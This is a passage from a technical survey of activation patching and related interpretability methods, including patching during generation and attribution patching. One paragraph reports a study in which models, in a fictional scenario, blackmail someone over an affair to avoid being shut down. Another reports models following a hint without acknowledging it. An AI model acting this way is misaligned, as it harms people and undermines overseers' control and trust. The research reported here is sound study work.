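A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, or changes behaviour in contexts that the experiment didn't test. The paper's example has two inputs of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs zero for all four inputs. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the hidden unit's output to 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural A input activates. In an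 extended version of the network, the same patch also produces a third output, C, in some contexts where the network would not otherwise produce it.

Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. The patch shows that the altered activation makes the network answer A, but not how the network recognises A.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they average natural activations whose variable values match those the patched activation should have. The penalty increases with the patched activation's distance from this average and with the angle between them. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

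They also tested a version that applies only to the directions representing the variables, using artificial data with ten classes. It reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions transferred better to a new set of classes. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence predicted worse transfer and accounted for 73% of the variation. But those runs used three different training objectives, so part of the relationship may reflect other differences between the objectives.

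Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The target itself may also be unnatural, because an average of natural activations can lack a property they all share. In their example, the average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of 0, but the network answers A only when the score is positive.

### Learned features

DAS looks for a variable that the researcher has already proposed. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations, without a hypothesis about the task. In the version Li and colleagues describe, an encoder turns an activation x into feature values f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

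f = ReLU(W(enc) x + b(enc))

x̂ = W(dec) f + b(dec)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the feature values, so only a few features are active at once. A behaviour that involves thousands of neurons may therefore involve far fewer active features, each easier to interpret than a neuron that serves many purposes.

The reconstruction x̂ is imperfect, and replacing x with it changes the model's computation before the researcher has altered any feature. This is the divergence that Grant and colleagues measured, in layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A researcher can avoid inserting the error by leaving x in place and adding only the intended change:

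patched activation = x + (new feature value − old feature value) × the feature's decoder direction

This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, but that remainder may also contribute to the behaviour, and patching features will not show whether it does. The value assigned to a patched feature also matters. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, which could push the activation far outside its normal range.

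A dictionary also contains far more units than the activation has dimensions. One 32 times as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream would have 24,576 features and 302 million pairs at a single layer, compared with 10,296 pairs of heads in the whole model. Testing only the active features shortens the list to 1,225 pairs if 50 are active. But it would miss a backup feature that becomes active only after another is removed, and different prompts activate different features. Interactions still make a mechanism hard to find, although sparse features make it easier to describe afterwards.

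### Separating the inputs a hypothesis fits

An interchange accuracy of 60% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right for every input, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. Li and colleagues developed a method to tell these cases apart. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly and patch between every pair of them in both directions. They link two inputs if both patches give the predicted answer, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

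Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small they had trained to compute (P AND Q) OR R, where each letter stands for a simple comparison between tokens. Using DAS, they found a direction that seemed to represent the final answer with an accuracy of about 78%. In the group where patching worked, P AND Q was always false, so the answer was R, and the direction probably represented R alone. They then added P AND Q to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the whole formula.

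One study of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct used prompts that list ten people, each filling a container with a liquid, and then ask who filled a particular one. It tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs had links. The hypothesis worked mainly for the first three positions and the last, and failed for the six in between. A classifier using the position selected new inputs on which the hypothesis was 90% accurate, and one using sparse autoencoder features selected inputs on which it was 98% accurate. Different mechanisms may therefore handle different positions, which an average over all ten would hide.

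However, high accuracy within a group can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that represents the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. Accuracy within a group is informative only if the group includes pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change.

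The method also takes a lot of compute, since 512 inputs form 130,816 pairs and each pair needs two patched runs. Li and colleagues mostly tested single-variable hypotheses, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact. The links also rely on the same patches as DAS, so an illusory direction could produce a large, consistent group. Partitioning shows where a patch has the predicted effect, but the checks on the direction are still needed to show that the model uses it.

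## Interventions on text generation and other processes that unfold over time

The experiments described so far mostly measure the model's output at one point, usually a single answer token. When a model generates a longer text, each token it samples becomes part of its next input, so a patch can affect the outcome by changing the text as well as the activations. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to hold the text constant.

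### How one patch spreads through a text

Suppose a researcher patches a head at the position of the tenth generated token. Later layers then compute different values at that position, and later tokens can attend to them, so the patch affects the rest of the generation even if the words stay the same. The patch also changes the probabilities for the eleventh token. If the model samples a different token as a result, every later step runs on a different text.

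Once the generated texts differ, activations at the same position in the clean and corrupted runs no longer correspond. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the clean and corrupted prompts share a template, so each activation has a counterpart. In two generated texts, the twentieth token may be a verb in one and a comma in the other. Copying an activation between them changes the topic, the grammar and the stage of the argument all at once.

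A researcher can avoid this by choosing one continuation y and feeding it to the model with and without the patch. The researcher can also let the model generate freely in both conditions and compare how often an outcome occurs.

Fixed-continuation effect at token t = distance between the next-token distributions with and without the patch, both given the prompt and y₁ … yₜ₋₁

Free-running effect = P(outcome when generating with the patch) − P(outcome when generating without it)

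The distance between the two distributions is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. The fixed-continuation effect measures how the patch changes the model's predictions for a given text, while the free-running effect measures how the patch would change the model's behaviour. In mediation analysis, the text is called a mediator, and fixing it removes the part of the effect that passes through newly chosen words.

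A patch's effect on next-token distributions over a fixed text can be very different from its effect on freely generated text. A small model continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 of 20 samples and with Yangon in the other 17. Suppose each name is a single token, and a patch raises the probability of "Naypyidaw" from 15% to 45% but has no later effect. On a fixed 30-token passage about Yangon, the patch shifts one distribution by 30 percentage points and leaves the other 29 unchanged, an average shift of one point per token. In free generation, it triples the rate of correct answers. Conversely, a patch that makes the model prefer "big" to "large" could shift many distributions without ever changing an answer.

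### How soon two runs diverge

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a patch shifts every next-token distribution by 1% on this measure. Two runs that use unrelated random numbers would soon differ even without a patch, so a fair comparison makes them share their random draws. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives the best possible result, which is that the two samples agree with probability 1 minus the total variation distance. Therefore:

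P(identical for 500 tokens) = (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 0.0066

The runs have about a 0.7% chance of staying identical for all 500 tokens. They have an even chance of differing within 69 tokens, and the first difference comes at token 100 on average. For a 90% chance of staying identical for 500 tokens, the shift per token would have to be about 0.02%.

Real patches don't affect every token equally, since many tokens are nearly certain from the context, but texts sampled with and without the patch are still unlikely to match. If the patch shifts 50 of the 500 distributions by 10% and leaves the rest unchanged, the probability of identical texts is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, the texts match until the patch changes the top choice at some step.

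The calculation rules out using the clean run as a token-by-token reference for a long patched run. The two runs may still solve a problem in different words and reach the same answer.

The number of places to intervene grows with the length of the text. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a 500-token continuation has 72,000 combinations of head and position, which form about 2.6 billion pairs. Testing each combination in free generation also requires regenerating all the text after it, and a single run gives little information about the probabilities of different outputs.

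### Patching between true and false answers

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) patched activations between correct and false completions of the same prompt, so that the two sides didn't differ in the question. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two false completions.

The patches replaced the whole residual stream at one layer and one generated token, after which the model continued freely. Each condition had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. Inserting an activation from a false run into a correct one produced a false answer in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%, at layer 24, compared with 12.5% for control patches from other prompts or other false runs and 10.4% for resampling without a patch. Akarlar concludes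 that it is easy to push the model into a false answer and hard to bring it back.

The asymmetry between correction and corruption may come from the baselines. The reported controls cover only correction. On the prompts used for the baseline, ordinary sampling was correct only 10.4% of the time, so most completions were false or unclassifiable without any patch. Across all 27 prompts, 55% of unpatched samples were false, according to the published counts. Fresh sampling may therefore account for much of a corruption rate between 54% and 88%. The right control would continue the correct runs from the same token without a patch, or with an activation from another correct run.

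The sweep over generation steps supports the same conclusion. It was meant to include step 0, where both runs have processed only the prompt and have identical activations, so a patch there changes nothing. Yet Akarlar reports corruption of 58% to 67% at every step. If that range includes step 0, most of the measured corruption would occur without a patch.

The claim that correction takes sustained intervention is also uncertain. At layer 20, the correction rate rose from 12.5% when Akarlar patched one step to 33.3% when he patched four. But the same one-step patch corrected 3, 5 and 7 of the 24 trials in three sweeps, so the eight corrections with four steps are only one more than the highest one-step count. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and the lack of statistical adjustment for testing 28 layers, and calls the best-layer results exploratory.

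### Patching chains of thought

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, 2026) tested how attention heads carry information from this reasoning to the answer. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems with two prompts, one whose worked example contained reasoning and one whose example gave only the answer. Both examples ended with "The answer is", which marks a comparable point in the two runs.

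For each token of the reasoning, they copied each head's output into the run without reasoning, always at the position just after "The answer is". They grouped the results by the part of speech of the source token. No single head moved the output meaningfully towards the run with reasoning, but inserting the three best heads for each part of speech together moved the output distribution substantially closer. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it.

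This fits the pattern of a computation spread over many components, but the selection method has the same weakness as single-component scores. Dura and colleagues chose the set by ranking patches that had almost no effect alone, so they could easily have left out a head that matters only in combination with others. The experiment also tests values from many moments in the source run but inserts them at only one moment and reads only the first answer token, so it doesn't measure how a patch changes the reasoning that follows.

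In a second experiment, Dura and colleagues set the selected heads to zero at every step while the model generated its reasoning, and counted the correct answers.

| Heads set to zero | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Chosen by patching, using distance between output distributions | 0 |
| Chosen by patching, using the answer's lead over other tokens | 2 |
| Chosen by the same distance measure, using random activations | 4 |
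| The same number of heads at random | 12 |

The selected heads matter more than random ones. But ablating heads chosen for their response to meaningless activations did nearly as much damage as ablating the selected heads, which suggests that the selection procedure partly finds heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Ablation also made the model lose the answer phrase, mix in the worked example and corrupt numbers. The heads support text generation in several ways, and Dura and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a reasoning circuit.

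Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, kept the written reasoning in place and patched the hidden states at its tokens with states from a run without reasoning. They compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with the fall from patching the same number of random positions:

Index = (reasoning fall − control fall) / (reasoning fall + control fall)

Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an index of 0.5. The index is zero when the result is negative or both falls are tiny. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the average index across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B.

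The index can be low even when the model used its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that an early layer may already have copied the relevant information to other positions, so patching the reasoning tokens at a later layer comes too late. The donor run also contains no reasoning tokens, so the inserted states don't correspond to the ones they replace. The comparison between models is also less reliable because the published entries for Qwen3-0.6B and phi-2 are identical in every column, and at least one is probably a mistake.

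### Counterfactuals with a fixed response

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used a fixed continuation to study an influence that model responses rarely mention. They asked two models whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong, with or without the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A keyword search of 500 responses per model found that at least 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion.

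Im and colleagues generated a response under each prompt, then ran both prompts on each response and compared the next-token distributions. Because the response is the same in both runs, every response token has an exact counterpart, and activations can be swapped position by position. They measured success as:

KL recovery = 1 − (remaining divergence / original divergence)

If the suggestion causes an average divergence of 0.050 and a patch reduces it to 0.042, the recovery is 16%.

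To find places worth patching, researchers trained a small network that edits the residual stream halfway through the model to make its output under one prompt match its output under the other. The most important edits were concentrated at the final question and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. The researchers then tested these places by patching the models' own activations. Patching the question and filler tokens together recovered 16.2% of the divergence in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. The most effective single group was filler in Gemma (11.4%) and the question in DeepSeek (11.3%). Recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as high as with the same number of random tokens.

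This is good evidence that these positions carry some of the suggestion's influence, including positions a reader would not think to check. But over 80% of the divergence remains, at least at the layer tested. The score also averages over all response tokens, so a patch could score well by restoring the wording without changing the verdict. Im and colleagues give examples of patches that change the framing, such as "determine" in place of "choose". A researcher would have to let the model generate freely to find out how often the same patches change the final verdict.

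### Resampling sentences of reasoning

In a long chain of thought, a sentence is often a more useful unit than an activation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. These 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

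For each sentence a model had written, one study generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different one. It kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of final answers. This is a free-running effect, because all the text after the replacement can change in response to it.

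Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an older method that stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The older method made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt. They explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by the plan, so a model that skips the calculation will probably do it a few sentences later. This resembles self-repair within one forward pass, except that the replacement appears in the text.

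The same paper comes closest to comparing fixed and free effects directly. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence while leaving the text unchanged, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence shifted. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for pairs of sentences less than five apart. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, and the two methods measure slightly different things, but a researcher still could not safely use one ranking in place of the other.

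An idea can reappear later in a text after the sentence expressing it is replaced. To address this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text, and counted the attempts. They used a fictional scenario in which a model discovers an affair and may use it for blackmail to avoid being shut down. They took 20 blackmailing responses from each of four models and resampled each sentence 100 times. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing plans had a larger effect. Part of that difference may come from the method itself, because a text with every version of the blackmail plan removed has little left that would lead to blackmail.

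They also found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, and similar sentences from other texts, changed the rate of blackmail very little. Such sentences had a much larger effect when the model produced them in context, with a 100% reduction for some targets. The inserted sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored or overrode them. A sentence the model wouldn't write can give a misleading estimate, as can a patched activation that no prompt would produce.

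In another experiment, which the paper compares to activation patching, the researchers moved reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 where the hint worked. For each, they chose one response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added the response's first sentence, then its first two, and so on, to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence.

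Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, appeared 30% less often with a hint. However, transplanting any reasoning that ends in B should make B more likely, even if no hint produced that reasoning. Transplanting unhinted responses that also reached B would show how much of the gradual rise in B's probability is specific to the hint.

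### Comparing the remedies

The experiments suggest four ways to handle the feedback from output to input.

| Method | What stays constant | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed continuation | The text | How does the patch change predictions for this text? | Misses effects that pass through new words |
| Shared random draws | The random numbers | How would this particular text have changed? | The answer depends on an assumed sampling mechanism |
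| Averaging over resampled continuations | The text before the intervention | How does the patch change the odds of an outcome? | Small effects need many runs |
| Intervention at every step | The rule for altering the component | Does the outcome depend on the component throughout? | Damage accumulates |

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give a way to use the same random draws in the original and altered models. They add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and choose the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. Suppose "Naypyidaw" has a logit of 1.0 and noise of 1.5, while "Yangon" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.2. The totals are 2.5 and 2.2, so the model writes "Naypyidaw". With the same noise, a patch that raises the logit of "Yangon" changes the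 choice only if the increase is more than 0.3. For a text that already exists, the method infers noise values that would have produced it and reuses them in the altered model.

With this method, Ravfogel and colleagues found that common ways of editing models have side effects. For example, edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions. But they stress that the result depends on how we assume the sampling works. Different mechanisms can produce identical probabilities before and after every intervention yet lead to different conclusions about what a particular sentence would have become, and we can't tell from the model's outputs which mechanism is right.

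Replaying Gumbel noise also makes the two runs disagree more often than they would under the ideal pairing used in the 0.7% calculation. If a patch moves 1% of probability from one rare token to another, the runs disagree nearly 2% of the time, because the unpatched run sometimes picks the old token and the patched run sometimes picks the new one, mostly on different occasions. The chance of 500 identical tokens then falls to about 0.005%. After the first difference, the runs apply the same random numbers to different contexts, so they are no longer a matched comparison. Replaying the noise can still keep a text similar to the original, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it as an adjustable control on similarity.

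Averaging over continuations avoids these assumptions but requires more runs. If a model is right half the time and a patch changes its accuracy by one percentage point, detecting that change at three standard errors takes about 45,000 independent continuations with the patch and 45,000 without. Using the same random draws in both conditions could reduce this number. If only 5% of paired runs end in different outcomes, about 4,500 pairs are enough. The reduction shrinks as the texts diverge and their outcomes become less related. With 100 continuations per condition, as in the sentence experiments, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the method is better suited to studying pivotal sentences than small contributions.

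Intervening at every step helps when the model would otherwise rebuild what a single patch removed. In preliminary tests during text generation, Akarlar removed a direction associated with false answers, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps. Repeatedly ablating several components could block this recovery, but it also harms everything else those components do. In the arithmetic experiment, even zeroing random heads cut the number of correct answers from 21 to 12.

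Zero and average values are available at every step of generation, but matching values from another run are not. A researcher could get them by running the model on the second prompt in parallel, appending the text that the patched model generates, and copying the activations across at each step. The patched model could then generate freely while the two runs stayed exactly aligned, as they do with a fixed response, but this would take roughly twice the computation. The second run would also increasingly process text that the model would not have generated from the second prompt.

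### Root causes in dynamic systems

Engineers face a similar problem when a machine fails and the fault could have started in any part at any earlier moment. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, ask whether the failure would still have occurred if one subsystem had behaved normally at one time. They describe each subsystem j with an equation of this form:

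state(t) = state(t − 1) + f(own state and inputs at t − 1) + noise(t)

A neural network learns f from data on normal operation. The method then works through the failed run in three stages:

1. calculate the noise that each subsystem must have received to produce the observed states;
2. replace the noise for one subsystem at one time with a normal value, and optionally replace its f with the normal one;
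3. simulate the rest of the run, and use a classifier to check whether the failure disappears.

Repeating this for every subsystem and time gives a ranking. Ideally, the score would be a Shapley value, which averages an intervention's contribution over all combinations of the others. With four subsystems and 20 time steps, there are 80 possible interventions and 2^80, or about 10^24, combinations. Weilbach and colleagues therefore test only one intervention at a time and ignore interactions. They justify this by assuming that several root causes rarely occur at exactly the same time. Their approximate Shapley value is therefore a single-component score. If either of two faults were enough to cause the failure, repairing only one would not change the outcome.

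On simulated data that met its assumptions, the nonlinear version of the method found the true cause in 94% of failures in a linear system and 90% in a nonlinear one. It was less reliable when the map of which subsystems influence each other was wrong. Removing one of the map's four connections lowered accuracy in the linear system to 47%. The method also traced high water in the River Ribble in England to an upstream measuring station. This is plausible, but the simulated repair didn't bring the flow below the threshold, possibly because the model left out rain, which affected all the stations.

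Some of these ingredients are easier to obtain for a language model than for a river. Researchers know the model's equations exactly and can record every activation and random draw, so there are no hidden influences like the rain. They also know which components can affect which others, but this narrows the search very little because nearly every component can affect all later ones.

The method lacks a standard of normal behaviour for text generation. A measuring station has an expected response to the water upstream, but nothing defines the normal output of head 9.9 at the 212th token of a new essay. Averaging the head's output over other texts would erase the content it is supposed to carry, and a correct run on the same prompt has usually produced different text by that point. The method also needs a reliable test for failure, which exists for arithmetic but not for most open-ended writing.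 It is also designed to find one fault at one moment. If a hint or a suggestion acts through small shifts at many tokens, as the transplant experiment indicates, repairing any one of them may not be enough to change the outcome.

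## Cheap screening scores and what they miss

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component tested, and a large model has too many components for that. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often begin with a screening score, an estimate of each component's importance that takes little compute, and patch only the highest-scoring components. Missing an important component because it scores near zero is a worse error than wasting a test on an unimportant one that scores highly.

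Screening scores fall into two families. Correlational scores are computed from runs of the model without any intervention. Gradient scores use derivatives to estimate what each patch would do.

### Scores from ordinary runs

| Correlational score | What the researcher measures | Why a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | How far a component's output moves between two conditions | Later components may ignore the part that moved |
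| Probe accuracy | How well a simple classifier can predict a property from the output | The model may not use the information |
| Attention pattern | Which tokens a head attends to | The head may copy nothing useful from them |
| Direct contribution | How far the output points towards the right answer's logit | Other components may make up for its loss |

Direct contribution looks the most causal of the four scores, and one run gives it for every component. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, it is zero for any component at an earlier token position, because the model computes its prediction from the last position. In the IOI task, it therefore misses the duplicate-token and induction heads, which act at the second "John". It also overstates the importance of the three name movers, since removing them has a much smaller effect than their direct contribution suggests.

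The software library *reward-lens* (2026) compares direct contribution with noising in reward models, which are language models trained to score responses for quality. In six comparisons, each covering 64 attention layers and MLPs on one pair of responses, the rank correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.3. It was negative in three, including the only two statistically significant ones. For helpfulness in one model, the last MLP contributed most to the score, at 5.60 units, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31 units, although its direct contribution was unremarkable.

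Six pairs of responses is a very small sample, and the large effect of patching the first MLP doesn't show that it computes how helpful a response is, because patching it changes the input to every later layer. Still, a shortlist based on direct contribution would have left out the components with the largest patching effects.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patches at once from gradients. Let f(m) be the logit difference when component M outputs m and the later components recompute. For a small change in m, f is close to a straight line, so:

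f(M(a′)) ≈ f(M(a)) + (M(a′) − M(a)) · (gradient of f at M(a))

Here a is the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, as before, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Rearranging gives an estimate of the noising effect, and the same steps from the corrupted run give one for denoising:

Noising effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · (gradient in the clean run)

Denoising effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · (gradient in the corrupted run)

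Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, yields the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes, to record the activations, and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as many. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads at each position separately.

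### A real effect with an estimate near zero

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. A score s sets the weight on the first token, w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and attending fully to that token adds 3 to the logit difference. The score is 10 on the clean prompt and −10 on the corrupted one. Patching the head's query, the vector that determines what kind of token it attends to, moves s from 10 to −10. The weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the logit difference falls by about 3.

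Attribution patching uses the slope of w at s = 10, which is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045. Its estimate is 3 × 0.000045 × 20 = 0.003. The weight is saturated, so small changes in the score barely change it, and the gradient gives almost no information about the effect of a large change. For a ReLU neuron, the estimate can be exactly zero. If the neuron's input is −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, patching the input raises its output from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is 0.

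*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. In the paper's tests, estimates that used the gradient halfway between the two values came close to the measured effects. But in this example, the halfway gradient fails in the opposite direction, because the slope of w is steepest at s = 0.

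| Method | Estimated fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 3.00 |
| Gradient in the clean run | 0.003 |
| Gradient halfway between the runs | 15.00 |
| Average gradient at five points | 2.58 |
| Recomputed attention weight, gradient for the rest | 3.00 |

The last two rows illustrate the repairs in EAP-IG and AtP\*.

### EAP-IG: averaging along a path

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to edges, the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them if the components are heads and MLPs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with integrated gradients, an older method for finding which parts of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

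1. blend the token vectors of the two prompts in several steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean;
2. run the model on each blend and compute the gradient at the input of the receiving component;
3. average these gradients;
4. multiply the average by the change in the sending component's output between the two original prompts.

They use five steps, so computing the gradients takes about five times as much compute as in EAP. If blending changed the score in the attention example evenly, the five points would be −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. At two of these points, the slope is steep enough to detect the effect.

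The averaging also makes it possible to measure damage by the KL divergence between the patched and normal output distributions, as researchers sometimes do. In the clean run this divergence is at its minimum, zero, so every gradient is zero and EAP would score every edge as irrelevant. The blended runs avoid this problem because their gradients are nonzero.

Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's performance each circuit kept. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP throughout. The gap was largest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits kept none of the performance until they contained 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP missed the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP. On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at about 60% when scored by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed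 80%.

EAP-IG's scores also had a higher linear correlation with exact patching than EAP's did, above 0.8 on every task. But EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 edges, where accuracy matters for building a circuit.

### AtP\*: two specific corrections

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation in attention. They combine the corrupted run's queries with the clean run's keys (the vectors that queries are compared with), recompute the attention weights exactly, and use gradients only for the rest of the model. They handle keys similarly. In the example, the logit difference is linear in the attention weight, so the estimate becomes exact. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

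The other correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 32-layer model, blocking the later layer would give 1.00, blocking the head's own layer would give 0, and blocking any of the other 30 would leave the estimate at 0.01. GradDrop divides by 31 instead of 32, so the score is 1.30/31, or about 0.04. That is still below the true value of 0.10, but it is about four times the original estimate, so the head is more likely to stand out in a ranking.

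In Pythia-12B, GradDrop moved three badly underrated neurons up the ranking. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompts. They recommend the full method for single pairs, only the attention correction for heads on larger datasets, and plain attribution patching for neurons. Their tests compared rankings, so they don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

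### How far to trust the estimate

Nanda found that attribution patching worked well for individual heads in GPT-2 small but badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a larger change. He suspected that the normalisation step caused the errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to work without normalisation, and attribution patching was no more accurate. The most likely remaining causes are the softmax and the MLPs' activation functions.

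Accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated with exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, so a screen validated on one model may not work on another.

Other fixes replace the gradient or correct the errors in the resulting estimates. *RelP* (2025) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards through a network by fixed rules. Li and Subramani describe this as running the same forward pass with a modified backward pass. Guided-AP, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reviews, uses a few exact patches to learn the systematic errors, then corrects the remaining estimates.

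### An accurate score for one component at a time

None of these repairs fixes the problems with the score they estimate. For example, the OR and AND circuits have smooth versions A + B − AB and AB, with A and B equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. In the clean run, the gradient for A is 1 − B = 0 in the OR circuit and B = 1 in the AND circuit. Both gradients match the exact noising effects, but attribution patching still gives both OR components a score of zero.

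EAP-IG behaves differently because blending the prompts changes A and B together. If both rise evenly along the path, the average gradient is 0.5 in either circuit. With five steps, it is 0.4 for OR and 0.6 for AND. EAP-IG would therefore detect an OR component that exact noising misses, which may help explain why its circuits sometimes kept more performance than circuits from exact patching. But it gives OR and AND nearly the same score. Averaging the noising and denoising effects has the same drawback.

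AtP\* and EAP-IG both return one number per component or edge, with no term for the interaction between a pair. Nanda notes that attributions within a layer add up, so the estimate for two heads in layer 9 is always the sum of their separate estimates. He adds that the method is badly suited to studying how several activations work together.

### Scores that predicted ablation in Pythia

Some correlational scores predict causal effects. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) computed how strongly each component's output feeds into later components. For a later attention head, they measured how much the output's contribution to the head's attention scores varied across tokens, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. For a later MLP, they measured the size of the output's contribution to the neurons' inputs. They then summed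 the results over all later heads or all later MLPs.

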